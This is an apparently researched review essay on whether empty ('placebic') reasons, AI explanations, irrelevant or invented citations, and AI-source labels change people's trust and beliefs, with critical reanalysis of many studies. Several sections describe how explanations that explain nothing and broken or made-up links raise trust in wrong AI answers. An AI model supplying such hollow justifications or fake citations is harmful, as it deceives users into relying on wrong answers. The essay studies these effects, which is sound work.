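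Later replications have had mixed results. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) reviewed them in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* and calculated that the original effect of giving a reason was d = 0.87 for small favours and 0.13 for large ones. For Folkes's studies they calculated an effect of about −0.03, but they pooled her different reasons, which hides the difference between good and bad ones.

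Heino and colleagues knew of only one published direct replication, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer in 2009. It supports the original finding, with effects relative to no reason of d = 0.67 for a placebic reason and d = 0.69 for a real one. But Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants, which could have changed the result if the exclusions depended on how people responded.

Two looser replications found smaller effects. In a 1998 study by Pollock and colleagues, a reason of either kind increased compliance with small requests by d = 0.43, or 0.22 excluding a group that also received another persuasion technique. A 1995 study by Slugoski found effects of 0.15 for requests that people saw as small and 0.21 for those they saw as large, so the effect was no stronger for small requests.

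Heino and colleagues also ran their own experiment with Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. Of 375 students, 280 accepted daily text reminders. The researchers randomly assigned these students to receive either plain reminders or ones that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Students wore the sensor for about 76 hours on average with the reasons and 75 hours without. An equivalence test ruled out effects larger than d = 0.3, or about eight hours over the week, in either direction.

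This is good evidence that the word "because" has no general power to make people comply, but weaker evidence about scripts. Wearing a sensor all week takes more effort than waiting for five photocopies, and the students had already agreed to do it. The reasons weren't empty either, since students learned from them that their data mattered to the study. About a quarter of those who answered a later questionnaire said they had read the messages on fewer than four mornings.

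Liang, Lee and Jang (2013), in *Mindlessness and gaining compliance in Computer-Human Interaction*, applied the idea to human-computer interaction. They crossed the same three types of request with small, medium and large favours to test whether people comply mindlessly because they lack the mental resources to think about the request or because they see too little at stake to bother. Their data fitted the second explanation, which is also closer to the one Langer and colleagues gave in 1978.

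### Was the reason empty?

Even if people do grant small favours more often when they hear "because I have to make copies", this would not show that they ignored the content of the phrase unless it carried no information. Its literal meaning adds almost none, since people use copiers to make copies, but a listener can learn other things from the fact that someone said it.

"I have to make copies" suggests that the asker has a need, perhaps an obligation to a teacher or an employer. Kahneman's summary changes the phrase to "I want to make copies", which loses that suggestion and makes the reason look less informative than it was.

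People also tend to assume that what others say in conversation is relevant and acceptable. Sally Jackson, a scholar of argument, calls this a presumption, a default that holds until something weighs against it. A person at the copier who hears "because" can presume that the stranger has an adequate reason for asking, even though the words don't state it. When the favour takes only a minute or two, finding out the reason would hardly be worth the trouble.

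Giving a reason is also a courtesy, because it acknowledges that the other person was there first and is owed an explanation. Some people may comply because of the courtesy, whatever they think of the reason. Liberman suggests other motives, including pity and a reluctance to argue with someone who talks like that. He also points out that the request without a reason was shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the "because" clause from the effect of saying more.

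These readings can also explain the results for large favours. Suppose people let a stranger go first when their goodwill outweighs the bother, and a courteous phrase adds a little goodwill. Many people facing a short delay will already be close to agreeing, so the phrase will persuade them. Few people facing a long delay will be that close, so the phrase will change few answers, though a stronger reason, such as being in a rush, can still change some. This roughly matches the 1978 table, and it doesn't assume that anyone acts without thinking.

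An experiment could separate the explanations by adding other phrases of the same length. If the phrase "if that's all right with you" worked as well as "because I have to make copies", courtesy would be enough to explain the result. The script hypothesis would gain support if people also accepted a "because" clause that suggested neither need nor courtesy. "Because I don't want to wait" comes close, and it did badly in Folkes's studies.

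### Complying with a request and believing a claim

The copier experiment measured whether people let a stranger go first, not whether they believed what the stranger said, which gave them little to believe. A person could find the reason absurd and still step aside because agreeing was easier than refusing.

Requests and claims also need different kinds of reasons. A reason for a request has to show that the favour matters to the person asking, which even a vague reason can do, but a reason for a claim has to make the claim more likely to be true. The advice "Replace the washing machine, because it needs replacing" would be no sounder if the chatbot giving it were polite or needed something. People may be more critical of an empty reason when judging whether a claim is true, or they may still accept it, especially if they can't assess the subject themselves. To find out, researchers have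 to attach empty explanations to an AI system's answers and measure what people then believe or do.

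## Empty explanations and unsupportive citations from AI systems

Developers often make AI systems explain their answers so that people can judge when to trust them. If people also respond to explanations that explain nothing, a company could use them to reassure its customers.

Experiments on empty explanations usually compare three groups who receive the same recommendation from an AI system. One group gets no explanation, another gets a placebic explanation, and a third gets a real one. If the system recommends replacing a washing machine, for example, the placebic explanation could be "because our analysis found that replacement is the best option", which only repeats the advice. The real explanation could give the price of the repair and the age of the other parts.

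Many studies leave out the placebic group and compare a real explanation with none. Their result combines the effect of what the explanation tells people with the effect of getting an explanation at all. The placebic group makes it possible to separate the two:

real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

Suppose people rate their trust in the advice at 50 out of 100 with no explanation, 58 with the placebic explanation and 60 with the real one. Without the placebic group, researchers would see a gain of 10 points and might credit all of it to the information about the repair. The placebic group shows that 8 of those points don't depend on that information. This comparison assumes that the two explanations are otherwise alike, but real explanations are often longer.

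The AI system also has to be wrong some of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that if the system is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well, so every kind of explanation appears to work.

### The meal-planning experiment

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the copier experiment to a nutrition app. They chose a low-risk task to match the small favour at the copier. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock-up of the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

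The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each kind of explanation. When the app asked for the mother's details, the placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real explanation was that "the algorithm calculates the need for calories and nutritional values" from the details and then creates a plan to reach the user's goal.

Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" on a five-point scale was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. The placebic and real groups had the same median on each of the other four statements about trust. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings easier to understand.

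None of the ten people who received no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten in each of the other groups. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09), and Eiband and colleagues presented their results as descriptive.

The placebic text also made a substantive claim, that the recommended meal would give the best result. The only reason given was that the algorithm had calculated this. The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Three others said they knew the salad would give a better result according to the algorithm, but they did not want to ignore her tastes. The claim about the best result may have influenced people more than the empty "because" clause did.

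Eiband and colleagues suggested that future studies use placebic explanations as a baseline. Some have done so, including *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models in place of human readers.

### Satisfaction and performance

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) by having 189 Americans decide when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments, but for fewer years. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. They then took a test of ten more cases without help and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

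During practice, 63 people got no explanations, 63 got placebic ones and 63 got ones the researchers called actionable. In a case where the best filing age was 70, the placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable one began "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", a rule people could apply to the next case.

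| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice, in years | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had seen actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.0025). The actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses than people who had seen no explanations (p = 0.04), but its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.07). The placebic explanations did not help. An equivalence test indicated that the average error with them was within half a year of the average with none.

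The placebic and actionable groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, and an equivalence test narrowly ruled out a gap of half a point on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048). But only one of the three statements behind this measure was about the explanations; the other two were about enjoying the agent or working with it.

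People also rated how much the explanations helped them understand, and they rated the actionable ones 0.30 standard deviations higher. That difference was not statistically significant, but the data did not establish equivalence either. People may have noticed a difference in usefulness that the questions about enjoyment did not measure.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. When a participant made a wrong move in practice, the agent recommended the right one. The placebic explanation for one puzzle was "This move is the most advantageous", and the actionable one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

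Satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly among people who saw actionable explanations, placebic explanations or none. On test puzzles without help, people who had seen actionable explanations scored higher than those who had seen placebic ones (0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that combined speed and number of moves), but not significantly higher than those who had seen none (0.110).

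The chess result is weaker evidence because Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts from the analysis, which cut the number of people in the test data from 97 to 70. Like dropping people who fail a manipulation check, these exclusions could have biased the comparison.

Neither experiment supported the researchers' prediction that placebic explanations would be more satisfying than none. In the chess study, the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, and the researchers suspected that this annoyed people. In the pension study, people who did better on the test were more satisfied with the practice (the correlation between error and satisfaction was −0.39). They answered the survey after the test, so their results may have influenced their ratings more than the explanations did.

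### Explanations that lower trust or make no difference

A bad explanation can also make people think less of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had 60 students review 40 pictures that a simulated AI system had labelled as cats or dogs. The system was right either 70% or 95% of the time. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw highlighted areas that had supposedly determined each label. These areas showed either informative features, such as the ears and snout, or uninformative ones, such as trees in the background.

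The students then predicted whether the system would label 50 new pictures correctly. Those who had seen irrelevant highlights expected significantly more mistakes than students in either of the other groups. When asked directly for the system's accuracy, they gave significantly lower estimates than students who had seen no highlights. Students who had seen sensible highlights did not give higher estimates than those who had seen none.

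Nourani and colleagues describe this as underestimating the system, since all the groups had seen it make the same proportion of mistakes. But a classifier that identifies dogs by the trees behind them may well fail on new pictures. The irrelevant highlights, although made up by the researchers, therefore gave the students a reason to doubt the system and were not empty in the way that "because they are necessary for the algorithm" is.

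In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether songs had finished first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants made their own choices for ten songs, then saw an AI system's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw what the researchers called bogus explanations, which ChatGPT wrote around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as though that line had determined the prediction.

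Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. The difference of 7.5 percentage points has a standard error of 9, so it is no evidence of a drop in agreement, although it is sometimes described as one. On average, people in both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. They may have been reluctant to switch because they had already committed themselves to an answer.

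People given bogus explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI (a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but this difference is also uncertain because only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly been given only the lyrics, artist and country, and nobody pointed this out when asked about the explanations.

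The effect of an empty explanation may also depend on whether it seems to come from a human or a machine. Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 491 people use a website presented as an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. The website attributed the system's rules either to people or to machine learning, and it gave no explanation, a placebic (empty) one or a real one. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine.

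"Human" here refers to human-made rules, since all participants dealt with a supposed AI system. People may assume that whoever wrote a rule had a reason for it, as they might with the stranger at the copier, but they have less basis for assuming this when a machine found the rule in data. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a study by Lee and colleagues in which placebic explanations for removing online comments made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased.

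### Why the results differ

Dual-process theories predict that empty explanations will have the most influence when little is at stake. None of these experiments varied the stakes, and the differences between tasks don't fit the prediction well. Planning lunch for an imaginary mother, guessing how old pop songs fared and checking pictures of cats are all low-stakes tasks, but the results differed.

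*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested a weightier decision. In the experiment, 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of an AI system's scores, which were 40% too low for three of the applicants. People who saw explanations stayed closer to these inaccurate scores than people who saw none, so more serious subject matter doesn't guarantee that explanations help people catch errors. Because no group saw placebic explanations, the experiment can't show whether people responded to the content of the explanations or just to having them.

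More of the disagreement comes from which outcome researchers measured. People who got an empty explanation did no better on a test about when to claim a pension, which is unsurprising because such an explanation couldn't teach them that. But it can make a system seem more open or competent, which would raise ratings of trust. In the meal-planning experiment, and perhaps the Eurovision one, people reported more trust with empty explanations than with none.

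But the two experiments by Shymanski and colleagues found no such gain in satisfaction. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, and these participants also learned the right answer after each practice case, whereas the meal planners never found out whether the salad was a good choice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* goes further and argues that comparing explanations is meaningless if users can check the answer. The experiment with cats and dogs is a counterexample, because the students could see whether each label was right, but the explanations still changed how well they expected the system to do on new pictures.

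The most likely reason for that result is that the explanations were visibly absurd. A patch of background is obviously a poor reason for calling an animal a dog, and the students rated those highlights as worse explanations than the sensible ones. The bogus accounts of song lyrics were just as unconnected to the AI's predictions but sounded reasonable, and most of the people who commented on them found them plausible. To test this properly, researchers would have to compare empty, absurd, and plausible but false explanations in the same task. Because most of the studies were small, much of the remaining disagreement between them may be due to chance.

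### Citations that do not support the answer

A citation resembles a very short explanation. It implies that an outside source supports the answer and that the reader could check this. Adding an irrelevant citation makes that implication false without changing the rest of the answer.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that people could hover over to see a web address. Some participants saw addresses from a web search based on the answer, while others saw addresses drawn at random from the citations for earlier questions.

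Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, a valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points. The effect of a random citation was 0.27 points smaller, a gain of only 0.13 over no citation. They report no direct test of that gain. Its standard error is at least 0.1, and probably larger because each person gave ten ratings, so the gain could easily be zero.

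Much of the 0.27-point gap in trust between valid and random citations is probably due to chance differences between the groups. People hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. In the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. To lower average trust by 0.27 points, each check would have had to lower it by about 2.7 points. But trust still averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people checked, and it did not fall significantly on the questions that followed.

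When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the benefit of the citation. But participants chose which citations to check, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look. Researchers would have to assign some people to check citations to tell these explanations apart.

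*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about bad references. It reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-written answers from Google to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links raised their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increases did not depend on whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education.

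These were ratings of trust and intentions to share, so they do not show whether people would have relied on a wrong answer because of a bad link. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance directly, but all of its links were real and relevant. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system also answered each question, and half of its answers were correct. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

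| AI's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and links, agreement was almost as high as for the answer alone, so the explanation undid most of the benefit of the links.

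The explanations contained arguments and figures, so their effect did not come from delivery alone. Some people clearly read them. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident in particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

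Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. As in the study by Ding and colleagues, people chose whether to look, so some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click.

Links also made wrong answers look better justified. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, people rated its justification 2.81 out of 7 without links and 3.90 with them. Their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43, although they agreed with the AI less often. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links could make wrong answers look more trustworthy and so increase reliance on them. The risk is greatest for readers who never click, since they cannot tell a good link from a bad one.

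## Labels that name an AI, a person or an expert as the author

A source label states, correctly or not, who or what produced a message. Governments have begun to require such labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that readers will treat it more critically.

In some experiments, labelling a text as AI-written made no detectable difference to how readers judged it. In others, the label lowered their opinion of the text, and in one it made false posts more credible.

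### One policy message under three labels

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message of about 100 words on each of four little-discussed policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Each person read one message, attributed to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", to "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", or to no one. The table gives the average results on 100-point scales.

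| Label | Rise in support | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

None of the differences between labels was significant. After adjustment for the policy and people's earlier views, support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label. The 95% interval (−2.89 to 0.80) includes a loss of nearly 30% of the messages' average effect of 9.74 points. Among people who passed the check on whether they believed the label, the interval extends to −3.74, or 38% of the average effect, though excluding the others may have biased that estimate. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96).

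The check was lenient, because people passed if they believed the label or had not wondered about the author before the researchers asked. The published paper reports that 92.0% of people who saw a label believed it. An earlier version gave 94.6%, which is the figure for the AI label alone, and said that 74 people in the human-label group had failed the check. The published number is 57, which fits the sample sizes. Both versions give the same estimates of the labels' effects.

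Older people seemed to mind the AI label more, but the evidence is limited. Among participants above the median age, in a sample that averaged 40 years, support was 3.13 points lower with the AI label than with the human one (−5.80 to −0.46). Among younger participants it was 1.14 points higher, which was not significant. The researchers divided the sample by five characteristics, including party and education, but corrected the age result only for having tested two age groups. When they treated age as continuous, its interaction with the label was not significant (p = 0.073). Support among older people was also not significantly lower with the AI label than with no label.

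Two features of the design may have limited the labels' effect. Every message contained statistics or findings from named organisations and a quotation from a named expert, so readers had authorities to consider whichever label they saw. The survey also reminded people of their earlier answer when it asked for their new one, which may have discouraged small adjustments. The reminder can't explain why the labels didn't change the accuracy ratings either, because people gave those only once.

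### Debates about conspiracy theories

A source label has more time to affect people in a conversation, because they keep interacting with the supposed author. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or humanlike style.

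Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model in which the label and style have no effect. A Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two models predict the data. The rival model had six extra terms, for the label, the style and all their interactions. If each unnecessary term made the rival model nine times worse, the Bayes factor would be about 530,000. The reported figure is therefore good evidence against the whole set of terms, but weaker evidence about the label alone.

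The "expert" label was also ambiguous. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who saw it clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The content was only loosely constant, because the model had the same instructions in both groups but replied to whatever each person wrote.

A later experiment with a similar design found a large effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and analysed data from 554 of them. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, or chatted with it about the fire service as a control. Some debaters knew they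 were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 with the human labels. The difference was 5.88 points (95% interval 2.58 to 9.17), and it did not depend on which kind of person the label named. The researchers had predicted a larger drop with the AI label, because they expected people to find correction by a machine less embarrassing. But participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom and self-image.

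This estimate is probably too large. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 185 in that group. They removed nobody from the AI-label group for suspicion, since those people were not deceived. If the 87 had been kept and none had changed their minds, the average fall with the human labels would have been about 8.8 points and the gap less than 2. If they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been about 4. Besides the label, the deception included an elaborate backstory and artificial delays.

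Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they left out people who had detected the AI, so exclusions can't fully explain the disagreement. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people had grown warier of chatbots by the time of their study, and that this wariness is stronger on health topics.

### Experiments in which the AI label lowers ratings

Other experiments asked people to rate a text but did not measure their attitudes before and after reading it. People usually rated the text lower when it was labeled as written by an AI.

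In a German experiment, 1,029 people read one argument for influenza vaccination, which the researchers had taken from material by medical experts. A line below the argument attributed it to ChatGPT, Germany's standing committee on vaccination, the committee working with ChatGPT, or nobody. They then rated the argument on five-point scales.

| Attributed to | Strength | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
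| ChatGPT | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Committee with ChatGPT | 3.32 | 3.70 |
| Nobody | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Committee | 3.57 | 4.13 |

The ChatGPT label did significantly worse than no label on both measures, and significantly worse than the committee label. Mentioning that the committee had used ChatGPT removed most of the benefit of the committee's name. The gap between the committee and ChatGPT labels was larger among people who trusted the committee, but it did not vary with trust in AI. Part of the gap therefore seems to reflect respect for the committee rather than dislike of AI.

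Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, asked 199 people in Britain to read imaginary dialogues about health, finance and politics. GPT-4 had written all the arguments. In one dialogue, Robert wonders whether to take an invented stomach medicine called Celunova, and Diane shows him a post recommending it. Participants judged how likely Robert was to take the medicine on a 100-point scale. Their answers averaged 56 when the post was labelled "AI-generated" and 71 when it was attributed to an average UK citizen.

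That question measures what people expect of Robert, so someone who found the post convincing might still give a low number because she thinks other people distrust AI. The question also repeated the label ("Given this AI-generated post..."), which may have suggested that the author was supposed to matter.

News headlines give a similar result. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested whether the label changed people's ratings of accuracy and their willingness to share. The label reduced both, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder (*People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*), whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. People assumed that an AI had produced the entire article. The label therefore suggested to them that no journalist had been involved, which the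 headline alone did not. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) summarise their findings in the title *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*.

Not every study of ratings finds a penalty. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, source labels had no significant effect on any of the five ratings young people gave advertisements about vaping. The result was the same among the 75% of participants who passed the manipulation check.

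### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that an AI label changes what people say about a text but not how the text affects them. To help test this, the next table gives the main results in standard deviations, which makes them roughly comparable. "I" means that the label lowered the outcome.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Outcome | Size of difference | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
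| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | Attitude change | 0.01 | |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human expert | Attitude change | 0.06 | |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | Rated accuracy | 0.02 | |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human expert | Rated accuracy | 0.06 | |
| Ballot and colleagues | Non-expert human | Belief change | 0.30 | I |
| German vaccination experiment | No label | Rated correctness | 0.27 | I |
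| German vaccination experiment | Expert committee | Rated correctness | 0.62 | I |
| Teigen and colleagues, health | Average citizen | Predicted effect on Robert | 0.64 | I |

The type of outcome does not explain why some rows show an effect and others don't. In the policy experiment, the AI label had no significant effect on ratings of accuracy either. Its estimated effect compared with no label has an interval of about −0.14 to 0.10 standard deviations, which excludes a penalty as large as the German one. In the debates about COVID-19, the label did affect how far people changed their minds.

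The choice of comparison explains more. In the German experiment, the penalty for the ChatGPT label was more than twice as large against a trusted committee as against no label. Naming a respected human author raises one side of the comparison, so the gap reflects more than distrust in AI. But the penalty against no label was also real, so the choice of comparison is only part of the explanation.

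The effect of an AI label may also depend on the text. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made health corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for it. The policy messages, with their statistics and quotations, may have been strong enough to hide a small penalty from the label. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, even a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

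Labels may also matter most when the strength of a message's evidence depends on where it came from. Images are the clearest case. Unlike an AI-generated picture, a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera was there. In two experiments, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. By contrast, whether a figure for college sports revenue is true doesn't depend on who wrote it.

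An AI label should weaken stories more than statistics, because a patient's story is testimony if a person tells it but not if an AI makes it up. Half the arguments in Teigen and colleagues' experiment were stories and half gave statistics, which allows a rough test of this idea. The type of argument significantly changed the label's effect only in politics, not in health, where the idea seems most plausible. But with about 25 people for each combination of label and argument, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference.

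Several of the studies that found a penalty were about health, but the topic alone does not explain the pattern. The advertisements about vaping showed no penalty, and Teigen and colleagues found one in finance as well as health. Familiarity with AI is another possible explanation. About half of the German participants had never used AI, compared with fewer than a fifth of the Americans who read the policy messages. But among those Americans, experience with AI did not significantly change the effect of the label.

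*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, but that AI communicators had less influence on people's stated intentions. The experiments ranged from newscasts to live chats, so penalties for AI communicators in some settings and advantages in others could cancel out in the average.

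An experiment could separate these explanations by using many messages, with and without supporting evidence, and giving each one an AI label, a human label or no label. Measuring ratings and attitude change in the same people would show whether the two diverge. For now, the choice of comparison and how much the evidence depends on its source seem to explain more of the variation in results than whether a study measured ratings or attitudes.

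### What the word "expert" adds

Many experiments that compare an AI with a human expert change two things at once. A doctor, for example, differs from a chatbot both in being human and in having medical training. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's experiment on a compulsory exam varied only expertise, since both supposed sources were human. The source's expertise mattered mainly to students with little at stake.

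Teigen and colleagues varied both features. Their expert AI was "explicitly trained" on data about the subject, and their human experts were a doctor, a financial analyst and a political analyst. The table gives the average judgement of how likely the person in the dialogue was to follow the advice.

| Subject | AI | Expert AI | Average citizen | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
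| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 73.2 |

Averaged over the three subjects, labeling the author an expert added about 5 points for an AI and 6 for a human. Changing the label from AI to human added about 13 points for non-experts and 15 for experts. The average citizen label scored higher than the expert AI label in every subject, though the difference was significant only in health.

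None of the gains from expertise was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. With about 50 people per label, each difference in the table has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. In a pilot study, people had rated the expert sources as significantly more reliable than the others. They may have accepted that an AI trained on medical data knows more without thinking that Robert would care.

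The policy experiment labelled both the AI and the human as experts, so it can't isolate the effect of the word "expert". A plain "AI-generated" label might have made the messages less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers may give less weight to a claim of expertise when it describes an AI. That would be reasonable if they doubt the claim means much, since any company can call its model an expert, while a doctor's title implies exams and a licence.

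The effect of personal stakes is also less clear for AI labels than for human experts. Dual-process theories predict that a label should matter little to people with a lot at stake, yet the largest effect of a label on belief comes from debates about COVID-19 with people who had negative attitudes to the vaccines. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about a subject may use the source as additional information rather than as a shortcut, which the elaboration likelihood model also allows. They did not vary the stakes, so their result can't show which of the two accounts is right.

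Knowing about an AI's motives may matter more to people than knowing that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two warnings about political bias rated the chatbot as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than a control group did. A warning of bias gives people a specific reason to discount an argument, which the label "AI-generated" does not. These results are all from human readers, and language models that judge answers may respond differently to authority labels.

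### A label that made false posts more credible

In an experiment in China, an AI label lowered belief in true information more than belief in false information, the opposite of what a useful warning would do. The researchers used GPT-4 to write eight short posts in the style of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four posts gave correct information about food safety or disease prevention, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each of 433 people rated all eight for credibility on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly chose which posts carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

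The notice lowered the credibility ratings of correct posts by about 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.71. People rated correct posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones without the notice, and about the same with it.

The researchers suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps false posts that sound factual. They suggest that readers also see AI as cold and poor at explaining, which hurts correct posts. This is speculative, because the false posts only imitated a factual style and the correct ones presumably sounded factual too. People with more negative attitudes to AI gained less confidence in the false posts about food. How much people cared about the subject made no consistent difference.

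The effect varied widely by topic. The notice raised the credibility of false posts by about 1.05 points for food safety, while the overall average implies a rise of only about 0.37 for disease prevention. Each figure is based on two posts. The researchers checked whether some posts were more credible than others in general, which doesn't test whether the notice affected some posts more than others. With four false posts in all, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the result.

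The finding also conflicts with the research on headlines, where the AI label lowered belief in both true and false items. Chinese readers may view AI more favourably, as the researchers propose, or the word "detected" may have suggested that some system had examined the post. Testing these explanations would require an experiment with more posts and several wordings, run in more than one country.

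### Labelling laws

Several of these experiments test labels like those that laws now require. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or manipulated content that they deploy. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. China's rules on marking AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. In the United States, two federal bills with similar aims were introduced in 2023 but did not pass.

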